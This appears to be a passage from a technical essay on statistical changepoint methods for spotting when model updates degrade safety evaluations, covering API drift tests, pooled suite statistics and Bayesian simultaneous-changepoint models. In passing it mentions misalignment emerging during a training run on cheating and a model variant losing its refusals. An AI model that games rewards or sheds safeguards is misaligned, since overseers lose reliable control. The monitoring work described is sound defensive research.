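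The safest choice for now is to run the whole fixed suite on every version. Testing only the items most likely to get worse would take less compute, but nobody has a dependable way to pick them. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether signals such as the model's confidence and the shift in its output probabilities could predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. Across six updates and six benchmarks, confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while probability shifts helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

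### When nobody knows the date

People outside the developer often don't know an update's release date. The best-known evidence that hosted models change comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, as Cacioli recounts. The share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) in *Test Before You Deploy*. They say this happened without a version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions were explicitly different. Because the study compared named versions, it is evidence of how much an update can change, rather than of a secret update.

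*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports more recent results from a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o, a dated version that the provider is supposed to leave unchanged. GPT-4o judged answers while another model learned which styles GPT-4o preferred. The main measure, how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and snapshot name, it was exactly zero in all eight.

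Liu infers that OpenAI silently updated the model, but nobody has confirmed an update. The May and June batches both went through a third-party proxy. When Liu used a different service on 27 June, the effect was back at about 1.0, so the shift apparently did not last. Another GPT-4o measurement in the same paper was also zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artefact. Eight exact zeros look more like a pipeline fault than a change in the model's preferences, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart with only two batches. A longer series of regular runs would have shown whether the shift persisted.

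Sometimes even the developer does not know the date of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how infrastructure bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had not retrained the model, so there was no release date to use for a before-and-after comparison.

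In a training run, too, the developer knows the date of every checkpoint but not the step at which a behaviour will change. In the Anthropic experiment on cheating, nobody had scheduled the step at which misalignment rose. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and other changepoint methods to training checkpoints to find when a language model starts to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

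A review after an incident may have too many known dates. Suppose a team discovers in November that its model has become easier to jailbreak, and its log contains thirty changes to weights, system prompts and filters since the spring. Comparing evaluation results before and after each change is itself a search. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among thirty dates raises the threshold to about 3.1, the same as for the search over nineteen dates. If changes follow each other closely, the runs before and after one change also reflect the changes near it.

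Slow erosion is a weaker argument for a changepoint model. Suppose five updates each lower a refusal rate by one point, from 90% to 85%, on a 200-item evaluation with ten runs of each version. Each step has an average z-score of about 1, so before-and-after tests would probably detect none of them. Comparing the latest version with the original gives a z-score of about 4.8 and requires only keeping the original scores. A search for a single break would also detect the decline, with a z-score of about 5.0 at the middle update, but the estimated date would be meaningless because there was no single break.

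### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Several groups have developed cheap ways to find the date of an update when it is unknown. Chauvin and colleagues send a hosted model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first words of its reply. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages several requests and checks whether the averages have changed more than random shuffling of the requests would explain. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions.

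Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were on open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. No provider confirmed a specific change. The alarm rule was improvised and required the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples to exceed its recent average by twelve standard deviations and also pass a fixed minimum. They mention CUSUM as a possible improvement but had not tried it. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities.

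Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if their measure stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four, which is a simple changepoint rule. One of the eight matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

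Other tests compare larger samples of text. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of a model's writing at different times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a provider's replies with those of a trusted copy of the open-weight model it claims to serve. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a safety evaluation. Its method tests continuously for a shift in a behaviour such as toxicity, with an adjustable tolerance for small changes, and needed hundreds of prompts to detect a shift.

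Most of these tests can detect a change but can't show whether the model became less safe. A new graphics card or a harmless software update can trigger them. They may be most useful for dating a change. An outside auditor could run one every hour and, when it raised an alarm, apply McNemar's test to the suite's results from before and after. This works only if the auditor had already run the suite, since nobody can test a model after the provider has replaced it. The hourly test also misses changes that don't affect responses to the monitored prompts, such as a new filter for biological requests.

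### Existing proposals for changepoint monitoring

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the general case for monitoring deployed models with changepoint methods. It proposes scoring each interaction for a property such as safety, reliability or refusal behaviour, and running online detection on the scores. After an alarm, operators could recalibrate the system, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature. The article is a short discussion piece with no data or simulations, and its alarm rule covers one stream of scores.

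*Who Drifted* (2026) tested alarms of this kind on two datasets. What it calls the industry standard is a rolling z-test at the 5% level, rerun after every observation. On streams where nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm 67% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of Page's CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% or less after calibration, but it detected a subtle real shift only 8% of the time on one dataset and 40% on the other.

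The paper's own method did better on both counts. It is one of a family of methods that treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of multiplying the starting stake by twenty, however long the betting goes on. Raising an alarm at that point therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5% without requiring a fixed end date. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the idea to the raw inputs and outputs of a generative model, again as a single stream.

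Other changepoint methods have also been applied to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the word at which a single reply starts to include invented material. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) searches for changepoints separately in two series describing groups of AI agents. The closest thing to a monitored suite is AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, a public tracker that tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It has three suites, including a coding suite that runs every four hours. The suites, which are described as "never blended", each have their own Page–Hinkley detector.

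No published method seems to pool several evaluation series from a language model to find a common break. Kübler and colleagues pool benchmarks using a known date, while the monitoring papers search for an unknown date in one series at a time.

### Giving known release dates more weight

A developer can use its release log in a Bayesian changepoint model without trusting the log completely. The model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible break date before anyone looks at the scores. The prior usually treats all dates alike, but it can give release dates extra weight and still leave some for every other date.

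Suppose a record has 100 daily runs, and so 99 possible break dates, three of which are release dates. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, which gives 0.24 expected unannounced changes in 100 days. If the developer guesses that each release has a 30% chance of shifting the suite, the three releases add 0.9 expected breaks, about 80% of the total. Given that there is one break, each release date has a prior probability of about 27%, and each other date has about 0.2%. The estimate for unannounced changes is rough, because most of the 37 were on open-weight models and a change that alters the first word's probabilities may not affect safety.

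The same weights can divide a false-alarm budget among the dates. If 5% is spread equally over 99 dates, the threshold is a z-score of about 3.5 on every date. If the three release dates share 4% and the other 96 share 1%, the threshold falls to about 2.5 on release dates and rises to about 3.9 on the rest. Under equal weights, a break with an average z-score of 3.9 would pass the threshold about 66% of the time on any date. Under the unequal weights, it would pass about 92% of the time on a release date and about half the time on any other date.

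The logged date may also differ slightly from the date a change reached users. The dip that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores came two days before OpenAI's announcement. The dip may have been noise, but an announcement can easily come after the change it describes, and a provider may release an update in stages. Spreading a release's weight over several days around the official date is therefore safer. The developer also has to fix these weights before seeing the scores, because when releases are frequent, anyone who spots a dip first can nearly always find a release close enough to attribute it to.

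If all the prior weight is on one date, there is no need to search for the changepoint, and only a before-and-after test remains. Knowing the date does not make up for too little data, however. If one run on each side of the update is not enough, the developer can wait for more runs of the new version or look for the same break in the other nineteen evaluations.

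## How does combining many series reveal a break that none shows alone?

Suppose an update makes a model slightly worse on all twenty evaluations in a suite, by one standard error each. A drop of that size on one evaluation isn't suspicious, because chance alone produces one at least as large about one time in six. Adding the twenty z-scores makes the shift easier to detect, because the real drops accumulate and the random errors partly cancel. The sum will average 20, and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of only √20, or about 4.5.

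That advantage disappears if the update affected only one evaluation. Looking at the largest z-score alone then works better, as the max-drop test of Kübler and colleagues does. A third option is to compromise by giving little weight to series that seem unaffected. The best choice depends on how many series have shifted, which nobody knows in advance.

### The same suite getting worse in different ways

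Suppose a developer runs 20 evaluations with independent noise and releases an update on a known date. Each evaluation has a z-score, signed so that positive means worse, and the developer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm.

Dividing the sum of the 20 z-scores by √20 gives a combined z-score. If nothing has changed, this score exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time, so 2.33 is the detection threshold. If all 20 evaluations shift by one standard error, the combined score averages 20 ÷ √20 = 4.47. This is about 2.1 above the threshold, so the test detects the change 98% of the time.

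The largest of the twenty z-scores needs a higher threshold because any of them could be large by chance. Each evaluation can be allowed only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 3.29. If each evaluation has shifted by one standard error, noise must add another 2.29 for it to reach the threshold, which happens 1.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty reaches it is 1 − 0.989²⁰, or 20%.

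The ranking reverses if one evaluation shifts by four standard errors and the rest stay put. The combined z-score then averages 4 ÷ 4.47 = 0.89 and detects the change 8% of the time. The shifted evaluation's z-score averages 4, which is 0.71 above the 3.29 threshold, so the largest z-score detects the change 76% of the time. If five evaluations each shift by two standard errors, the combined z-score averages 10 ÷ 4.47 = 2.24, just under its threshold, and detects the change 46% of the time. Each of the five has a 9.9% chance of exceeding 3.29, so the largest z-score detects the change 41% of the time.

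The table adds a case in which some scores improve, and three more tests. The first runs the sum and largest z-score tests together, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The second adds the squares of the z-scores. The third, in the last column, assumes advance knowledge of which evaluations would shift and by how much.

| Shift in standard errors | Sum | Largest | Both at 0.5% | Sum of squares | Shifts known |
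|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 worse by 1 | 98% | 20% | 97% | 56% | 98% |
| Five worse by 2 | 46% | 41% | 51% | 56% | 98% |
| One worse by 4 | 8% | 76% | 71% | 41% | 95% |
| Three worse by 2, two better by 2 | 3% | 27% | 21% | 56% | 98% |

Someone who knew the shifts would weight each z-score by its expected shift, including the sign, and ignore the evaluations that did not shift. The gap between that column and the others shows how much is lost by not knowing the shifts. The plain sum loses nothing when every evaluation shifts equally, because equal weights are then the right ones. Running both tests does nearly as well as the better one in every row, and it does better than either when five evaluations get worse.

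When the date is unknown, the developer computes a CUSUM z-score for every series at each candidate date, combines them across the suite, and takes the date with the largest combined value. Searching each series separately and then looking for matching dates works poorly, as Cho (2016) explains in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*. Each estimated date has its own error, so breaks that happened together may be given different dates, and no series benefits from the evidence in the others.

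### Why a single safety index hides changes

If the scores are on a common scale of standard errors, a safety index that averages the suite has the same detection rates as the sum, because the average is the sum divided by 20. The index detects a break very well when all the evaluations get worse together. But when three get worse and two improve, most of the signal cancels, and the detection rate drops to 3%.

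Another problem with an index of raw percentages is that the noisiest evaluations dominate it. In the earlier table of Anthropic's figures, the one clear change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was the 2.3-point fall in harmless replies to harmful requests. Averaging that row with the other three, after reversing the sign for refusals of benign requests, gives a fall of 1.1 points with a margin of 5.3, so the change is no longer clear. Almost all of that margin comes from the child-safety and self-harm conversations, where the results may not have changed.

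Converting each change to a z-score before averaging fixes the second problem but not the first. Squaring the z-scores before adding them fixes both, since a fall of two standard errors and a rise of two each contribute four. In the table, the sum of squares does equally well whether the five shifted evaluations all get worse or some improve. It does much worse than the plain sum when all 20 shift slightly in the same direction, because squaring discards the direction they share.

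### Pooling squares across DNA samples

The sum of squares came into this literature from genetics. Some people have extra or missing copies of a stretch of DNA, which makes laboratory readings along that stretch higher or lower than normal. The change begins and ends at the same positions in everyone who has it, but the stretch may be too short to detect in any one person's sample. Zhang, Siegmund and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting Simultaneous Change-points in Multiple Sequences*, treated each sample as a series, with position along the chromosome in place of time. At each candidate stretch, they squared every sample's z-score and added the squares.

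When nothing has changed, the sum of N independent squared z-scores follows a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom. For 20 series, the sum averages 20 and exceeds 37.6 only 1% of the time. A search over many overlapping stretches needs a higher threshold, and Zhang and colleagues derived a formula that gives it without simulation.

Every unaffected sample adds about 1 to the sum of squares, plus noise, which can hide a change carried by only a few samples. Siegmund, Yakir and Zhang (2011), in *Detecting simultaneous variant intervals in aligned sequences*, reported that the sum can have little power when fewer than about 5% of samples carry a change. They proposed shrinking the contribution of any sample with only weak evidence. In their calculations for 100 samples, pooling this way had no advantage over separate scans when one sample carried the change, but a substantial advantage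 when two did.

They checked this on real data from 62 samples, which included pairs of repeat measurements from the same person and families of two parents and a child. A variant found in one measurement but not its repeat, or in a child but neither parent, was probably a mistake. The new statistic produced fewer such inconsistencies than the sum of squares for a given number of detections. A developer could try something similar by splitting each evaluation's items into two halves and checking whether both halves give the same date for a break.

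### Building the mixture statistic

In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) adapted this approach to data that arrive one run at a time. They assume that the noise in each series is independent and normally distributed, and rescale each series to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before any change. In a safety suite, the developer would also flip signs where needed so that a harmful shift is positive.

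Suppose that one series shifts by μ after run k, and that the latest run is t. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the scores since run k are with that shift and without it. For normally distributed scores y, its logarithm is

log likelihood ratio = sum over runs k+1 to t of (μy − μ²/2)

Nobody knows μ, so Xie and Siegmund use the value that fits the data best. That is the average score since run k, or zero if the average is negative, since they are looking only for increases. Define U as the sum of the scores since run k divided by √(t − k), with negative values replaced by zero. U is the z-score for a harmful shift since run k, and putting the best-fitting μ into the formula reduces it to

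log likelihood ratio = U²/2

This applies to a series that has shifted. Xie and Siegmund suppose that each series has a probability p0 of being affected, independently of the others. An unaffected series has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the average over the two possibilities is 1 − p0 + p0 × exp(U²/2). Because the series are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add:

G(k) = sum over all series of log(1 − p0 + p0 × exp(U²/2))

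After each run, the procedure computes G for every recent starting date k and raises an alarm if the largest value reaches a threshold b. Because it adds the series before taking the largest value over k, all the series must share one changepoint. An alternative statistic by Mei lets each series have its own.

The choice of p0 determines how much a weak z-score counts. The next table gives the contribution of one series to G.

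| U | p0 = 1 | p0 = 0.1 | p0 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.29 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 5.70 | 3.43 |

With p0 = 1, the formula is the sum of U²/2, a one-sided version of the sum of squares. Sixteen series at U = 1 then count as much as one series at U = 4. With p0 = 0.1, it takes about 90 series at U = 1 to match that one series, and with p0 = 0.01, about 530. As p0 approaches zero, the largest U dominates the total and the procedure behaves much like the maximum.

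For a strong signal, a series contributes close to U²/2 + log(p0), so log(1/p0) acts as a penalty on each series. U²/2 exceeds this penalty once U is above about 2.1 at p0 = 0.1, or about 3.0 at p0 = 0.01. Series below that level still contribute a little, which is why statisticians call this soft thresholding.

In a safety suite, a method that ignores improvements can miss a warning, since an improvement can be one, as it was in the Google training run. The 2011 version by Siegmund and colleagues uses U² without removing negative values, so it responds to shifts in either direction. Detecting both directions requires a somewhat higher threshold. In the example of 20 evaluations, the threshold for the largest z-score would rise from 3.29 to 3.48, and the chance of detecting one evaluation that worsens by four standard errors would fall from 76% to 70%. I think that reduction is acceptable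 in most suites.

### How quickly it raises an alarm

Xie and Siegmund compared the procedures in simulations with 100 series, setting each threshold so that the average run length was about 5,000 runs. The table gives the average number of runs until detection when every affected series shifts by one standard deviation of a single run's score. That is about two points on the 200-item evaluation used earlier, with a 90% refusal rate.

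| Series affected, of 100 | Largest | Mixture, p0 = 0.1 | Mixture, p0 = 1 | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The maximum is fastest only when a single series shifts. With three affected series, the mixture with p0 = 0.1 is four runs faster than the maximum, and with ten it takes about half as long. The mixture is close to the fastest procedure in every row. Mei's statistic is slower than the mixture throughout, though the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because all the simulated changes happen at once.

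The delay is roughly 2b divided by the sum of the squared shifts, so halving every shift should roughly quadruple it. In the simulations, reducing the shift in a single affected series from 1 to 0.7 raised the mixture's delay from 31.6 to 59.4 runs, close to the predicted doubling. The approximation is poor when many series shift and detection takes only a few runs.

Xie and Siegmund also tested a version that assumes the size of the shift in advance. With one affected series and a correct guess of 1, it took 29.1 runs to detect the shift, compared with 31.6 for the version that estimates the size from the data. When the true shift was 0.7 and the guess was still 1, it took 63.3 runs, compared with 59.4. Estimating the size therefore adds very little delay, which is useful when evaluations in a suite may shift by different amounts.

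A moderately wrong p0 also does little harm. With 30 series affected, the delay was 3.2 runs for p0 = 0.3 and 3.6 for p0 = 0.1. With ten affected, the delays were 6.5 and 6.7. Xie and Siegmund conclude that guessing somewhat too high is better than guessing too low. Siegmund and colleagues had favoured a lower p0 for DNA data, where 0.01 did almost as well as 0.1 even when a tenth of the samples carried the change. The differences behind both recommendations are small, and it matters more to avoid a gross mismatch, such as p0 = 1 for a change in one series of a hundred.

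To guard further against a wrong p0, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two mixtures side by side, one with a low p0 and one with a high p0, and raising the alarm when either passes its threshold. With 400 series, they compared a pair using 0.02 and 0.33 with a single mixture using 0.1. The pair reduced the delay from 27.1 to 22.9 runs when two series shifted by one standard deviation, and from 12.0 to 10.5 when 100 series shifted by 0.3. The delays were almost the same when 40 series shifted by 0.7.

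A suite of 20 has less room for a mismatch, because a single affected evaluation is 5% of the total. I would start with p0 between 0.1 and 0.2 and simulate the false-alarm rate for the suite. The delays in the table don't carry over directly, because they come from five times as many series and an average run length of 5,000, which means one false alarm in nearly 14 years of daily runs. They also assume that the developer knows each baseline exactly and that the noise is independent across series, which is doubtful when the evaluations share a judge model.

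### Letting the data choose how many series to count

Higher criticism avoids choosing p0. The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976, in which a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a z-score for the number of significant results, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended it by trying many significance levels and keeping the largest z-score:

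HC = max over α of √N × (fraction significant at α − α) ÷ √(α(1 − α))

If five of 20 evaluations show a significant shift at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one on average, the z-score of that count is 4.1. A strict level such as 0.1% is suited to detecting a few large shifts, and a looser one to detecting many small shifts.

Donoho and Jin studied sparse changes, which affect fewer than √N of N series. They proved that, as N grows, higher criticism detects any such change that the best possible test could detect, without knowing how many series shifted or by how much. The maximum across series works equally well only when fewer than about the fourth root of N have shifted, and Fisher's method fails whenever fewer than √N have. For 20 series, √N is about 4.5 and the fourth root is about 2.1.

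But these limits describe very large collections, and I would not choose a test for 20 evaluations based on them. Donoho and Jin's simulation used a million series, a thousand of them shifted. For one very faint type of change, they calculated that the expected signal would be weaker than the typical noise even with ten billion series. The normal approximation is also unreliable in a small suite. It gives a probability of about one in 50,000 for a z-score of 4.1, but the exact probability of five or more significant results out of 20 is about one in 400.

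They also found that the smallest p-value can make the statistic erratic, and recommended a version that considers only significance levels above 1/N. With 20 evaluations, that means levels above 5%, so a z-score of 6 would count no more than one of 1.7. That is bad for a safety suite, where one severe failure matters a great deal.

Chan and Chen (2017), in *Multi-sequence segmentation via score and higher-criticism tests*, applied these ideas to DNA readings from 26 brain-tumour patients, a collection of about the right size. They compared higher criticism with a score test, a close relative of the mixture statistic. Higher criticism tended to rank changepoints higher where one patient had a large z-score, and the score test where many did. The number of changepoints also depended heavily on how the threshold was set. The score test found 26 changepoints with a threshold from simulated normal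 noise and 17 with one from shuffling the actual readings.

Cho's double CUSUM selects the number of series more directly. At each candidate date, it ranks the series by their absolute CUSUM z-scores. For every possible m, it then compares the average of the top m with a reduced average of the rest, and it keeps the largest scaled difference. It is called double because it runs a CUSUM over dates and then a similar calculation down the ranked list.

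For example, suppose that at some date five of 20 evaluations have z-scores of 2.5 in either direction and the other fifteen have 0.8. One version of Cho's formula gives 1.9 for m = 1, 4.5 for m = 5 and 3.9 for m = 20, so the method pools five series. Cho cautions that the chosen set is not a reliable list of the series that changed. In a noisy record, some affected series may have z-scores too small to help, and the method does better without them.

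### Where sparse becomes dense

Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, worked out how strong a change must be before any test can detect it reliably. They measure strength by the sum of the squared shifts, scaled for the number of runs before and after the break, which in the terms used here is the sum of the squares of the average z-scores. "Minimax" means the test must cope with the worst case among all changes of a given strength that affect at most s of the p series.

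The best way to combine the series depends on whether the number that change, s, is above or below about √(p × log log(8n)), where p is the number of series and n is the number of runs. Above that boundary, the change is dense, and it is best to add the squares of all the z-scores. Below it, the change is sparse, and it is best to add only the squares of z-scores that pass a cutoff. The number of runs hardly affects the boundary, because the double logarithm grows extremely slowly. For 20 evaluations, the boundary is 5.7 series with 20 runs and 6.2 with 100, so a change in one or two scores is sparse and a change in ten is dense.

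The boundary is only a rough guide for a suite this small. The theorem gives the required strength up to an unknown constant factor, and with 20 series and 20 runs its formula gives 4.5 for a change in one series and 5.7 for a dense change. The gap between the two strategies widens with hundreds or thousands of series. Liu and colleagues also show that a test can try several values of s at once and match the rate of a test given the true value. This supports running a sum and a maximum together, or two mixtures, rather than predicting how many scores an update will affect.

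The theorem also implies that if every evaluation shifts by the same amount in an unknown direction, the smallest detectable shift falls with the fourth root of the number of evaluations, so halving it takes sixteen times as many evaluations. If all the shifts are known to be in the harmful direction, halving it with the plain sum takes only four times as many. Simulations that leave out mixed directions can make pooling look better than it would be in practice. For example, *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) gives all the affected series in its simulations a shift of the same size and sign.

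The boundary between sparse and dense changes is specific to shifts in the average score. *Minimax rates in variance and covariance changepoint testing* (2024) found no comparable transition when the change is in how the series vary together. The boundary also depends on extreme values being rare in the noise. According to *Robust mean change point testing in high-dimensional data with heavy tails* (2023), when they are common enough, a sparse change is as hard to detect as a dense one.

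An evaluation suite can easily produce extreme values. If a judge model fails to read the replies and scores them all as zero, one series gets an enormous z-score, which looks like a severe sparse change. The maximum and a mixture with a small p0 are the most prone to false alarms from such errors. Xie and Siegmund suggest ignoring starting dates so recent that they cover only about one run, so that a single bad run can't raise the alarm alone unless it is too extreme. This slightly delays the alarm for a large, real change, so a developer may prefer to rerun the suspicious evaluation immediately.

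## How does a shared-changepoint prior decide when a break occurred and which series it hit?

A pooled statistic such as Xie and Siegmund's can flag a date, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular evaluation changed on that date. The user must also guess beforehand what share of the series a change will affect. BASIC (Bayesian Analysis of Simultaneous Changepoints) is a Bayesian model that gives these probabilities and, with enough data, estimates the share that changes tend to affect. Fan and Mackey (2015), in *Empirical Bayesian Analysis of Simultaneous Changepoints in Multiple Data Sequences*, developed it for DNA readings and share prices.

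### The BASIC model

BASIC describes how a table of scores, with a row for each series and a column for each run, could have come about. Every date first draws a number q between 0 and 1 from a prior. Each series then breaks at that date with probability q, independently of the others. A series that breaks draws a new level from a second prior and keeps it until its next break, and its scores scatter around that level. For series j at run t:

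q(t) = a draw from the prior on break rates

Z(j, t) = 1 with probability q(t), otherwise 0

level(j, t) = a new draw if Z(j, t) = 1, otherwise level(j, t − 1)

score(j, t) = a draw from a chosen distribution around level(j, t)

The new level does not depend on the old one, so rises and falls both count as breaks, and opposite movements cannot cancel.

Breaks cluster because all the series on a date share one break probability, q. Suppose q is 0 on 95% of dates and 0.4 on the rest, so that each series breaks on 2% of dates. If twenty series broke independently at that rate, eight or more would break together about once in 400 million dates. With the shared q, that happens on about 3% of dates. When q is 0.4, eight of the twenty break on average, but any number from none to all can break.

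### From 49 to 1.5

To decide whether a series broke at a given date, BASIC multiplies the prior odds of a break by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the scores are with a break than without one. With the prior above, and no information about the other series, the odds of a break are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49, so reaching even odds takes a Bayes factor of 49. If another series definitely broke at that date, q cannot be 0, so it must be 0.4. The prior odds are then 0.4 to 0.6, and a Bayes factor of 1.5 is enough to reach even odds.

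For refusals and other yes-or-no results, the Bayes factor comes from the binomial distribution. Take a stretch of runs with M answers, of which Y are refusals. If the refusal rate has a beta prior with parameters a and b, the probability of the stretch, averaged over every possible rate, is proportional to

P = B(a + Y, b + M − Y) ÷ B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The Bayes factor for a break is P for the runs before it, times P for the runs after it, divided by P for all the runs treated as one stretch. Fan and Mackey give the formula for single yes-or-no observations. Solari (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation*, gives the version for counts, in which the number of items can differ between runs and a missing run simply drops out.

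The next table applies this to a 200-item evaluation run ten times before a date and ten times after it. The model refuses exactly 90% of the items before the date. Under the prior, all refusal rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely.

| Refusal rate after the date | Bayes factor | Probability of a break, nothing known about other series | Probability of a break, another series broke there |
|---|---|---|---|
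| 90% | 0.024 | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 87% | 2.1 | 4% | 58% |
| 86% | 51 | 51% | 97% |

Pooling matters most for the three-point fall, where the same twenty scores give a 4% probability of a break in one case and 58% in the other.

These Bayes factors are much smaller than the likelihood ratios the mixture statistic uses. For the four-point fall, the best-fitting pair of rates makes the data about 2,000 times more probable than a single rate does, while the Bayes factor is 51. The Bayes factor is smaller because it averages over all the rates the series could have moved to, most of which fit badly. If an evaluation has always scored between 80% and 100%, a uniform prior wastes most of its probability on lower rates. A beta prior centred on 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, raises the three Bayes factors to 0.14, 10 and 230.

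The prior for the levels therefore matters about as much as the prior for the breaks. A single prior for the whole suite would have to be broad, because in Anthropic's figures benign refusals are near zero and self-harm scores are around 60%. BASIC allows a separate prior for each series, and a safety suite should use that option.

### Twenty faint breaks at once

In practice, nobody knows for certain that another series broke. BASIC has to infer q from the whole column. With the two-value prior, the odds that a date has q = 0.4 are

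odds = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × product over all series of (0.6 + 0.4 × Bayes factor)

Each factor in the product has the same form as a term in Xie and Siegmund's mixture statistic with p0 = 0.4, except that it averages over possible levels instead of using the best-fitting shift.

Suppose all twenty evaluations fall from 90% to 87%, with ten runs on each side of the drop and the uniform prior. Each drop multiplies the odds of a break at that date by 1.44, and together they multiply the odds by about 1,500. This brings the odds to about 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. Yet the probability that any particular evaluation broke is only 58%, little better than a guess. A developer could justifiably start an investigation on this evidence, but could not conclude that a specific behaviour had got worse.

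Solari analyses a stricter model, in which every series breaks whenever one does. It multiplies the Bayes factors of all the series. If five evaluations fall by four points and fifteen stay at 90%, the product is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is overwhelming evidence against a common break. BASIC gives a break on that date a probability of 99%, because each unchanged evaluation multiplies the odds of a break by 0.61, compared with 0.024 in the strict model. The strict model is a poor fit for most suites, since ordinary model updates often seem to shift only a few scores.

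BASIC's own prior can also be too strict about sparse changes. A break in one series needs a Bayes factor of 49 for even odds when the other nineteen series are unknown. If those nineteen clearly did not break, q = 0.4 becomes implausible, because it would leave them all untouched on only about one date in 16,000. The remaining series then needs a Bayes factor of about 780,000 for even odds. Under BASIC, a four-point fall in one evaluation would have even odds of being a break if the other results were unknown, but almost no chance if they clearly had not changed.

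The remedy is to put some of the prior on small values of q. Fan and Mackey's default starting prior gives q = 0 a weight of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over a grid in steps of one series. For twenty series, the grid runs from 0.05 to 0.45, and the threshold for a single broken series among nineteen unbroken ones falls from 780,000 to about 1,900, still far above 51. A total loss of refusals, as in the early GPT-6.2 variant that SecureBio tested, would pass any of these thresholds, but a moderate decline in one evaluation would not, so a separate test on each series is also worth running. The grid should also extend above one half if the developer wants to allow for changes that hit most of the series.

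BASIC treats all series alike, so it cannot capture a pattern in which two cyber evaluations usually break together and a third rarely breaks with them. *Bayesian Model for Multiple Change-Points Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Harlé, Chatelain and colleagues, 2014) gives every combination of series its own probability, but for twenty series that means more than a million probabilities.

### Searching through the possible patterns

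The calculations so far considered a single date. A record of twenty series and twenty runs has 380 places where a break could occur, so there are about 10¹¹⁴ possible patterns of breaks. BASIC samples these patterns with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly changes part of a pattern and, in the long run, visits each pattern in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round of sampling has three steps.

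The first step goes through the rows, redrawing all the breaks in one series while the others stay fixed. The prior probability of a break at each date depends on how many other series currently break there, so with the two-value prior it is 0.4 at some dates and almost zero at the rest. A backward pass computes the probability of the scores from each possible break onwards, and a forward pass then draws the breaks in order.

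The second step goes through the columns one date at a time and redraws the whole set of series that break at each date. The third step tries to move all the breaks at a date to the previous or next run.

The method includes the column and shifting steps because a shared break is hard to move one series at a time. To shift a break in eight series by one run, a simple sampler would have to pass through patterns in which some of the eight break at one run and some at the next, and the prior makes such patterns very improbable. In Fan and Mackey's test on 50 series of 10,000 points, a sampler of this kind did not consistently match their method's accuracy in the same computing time.

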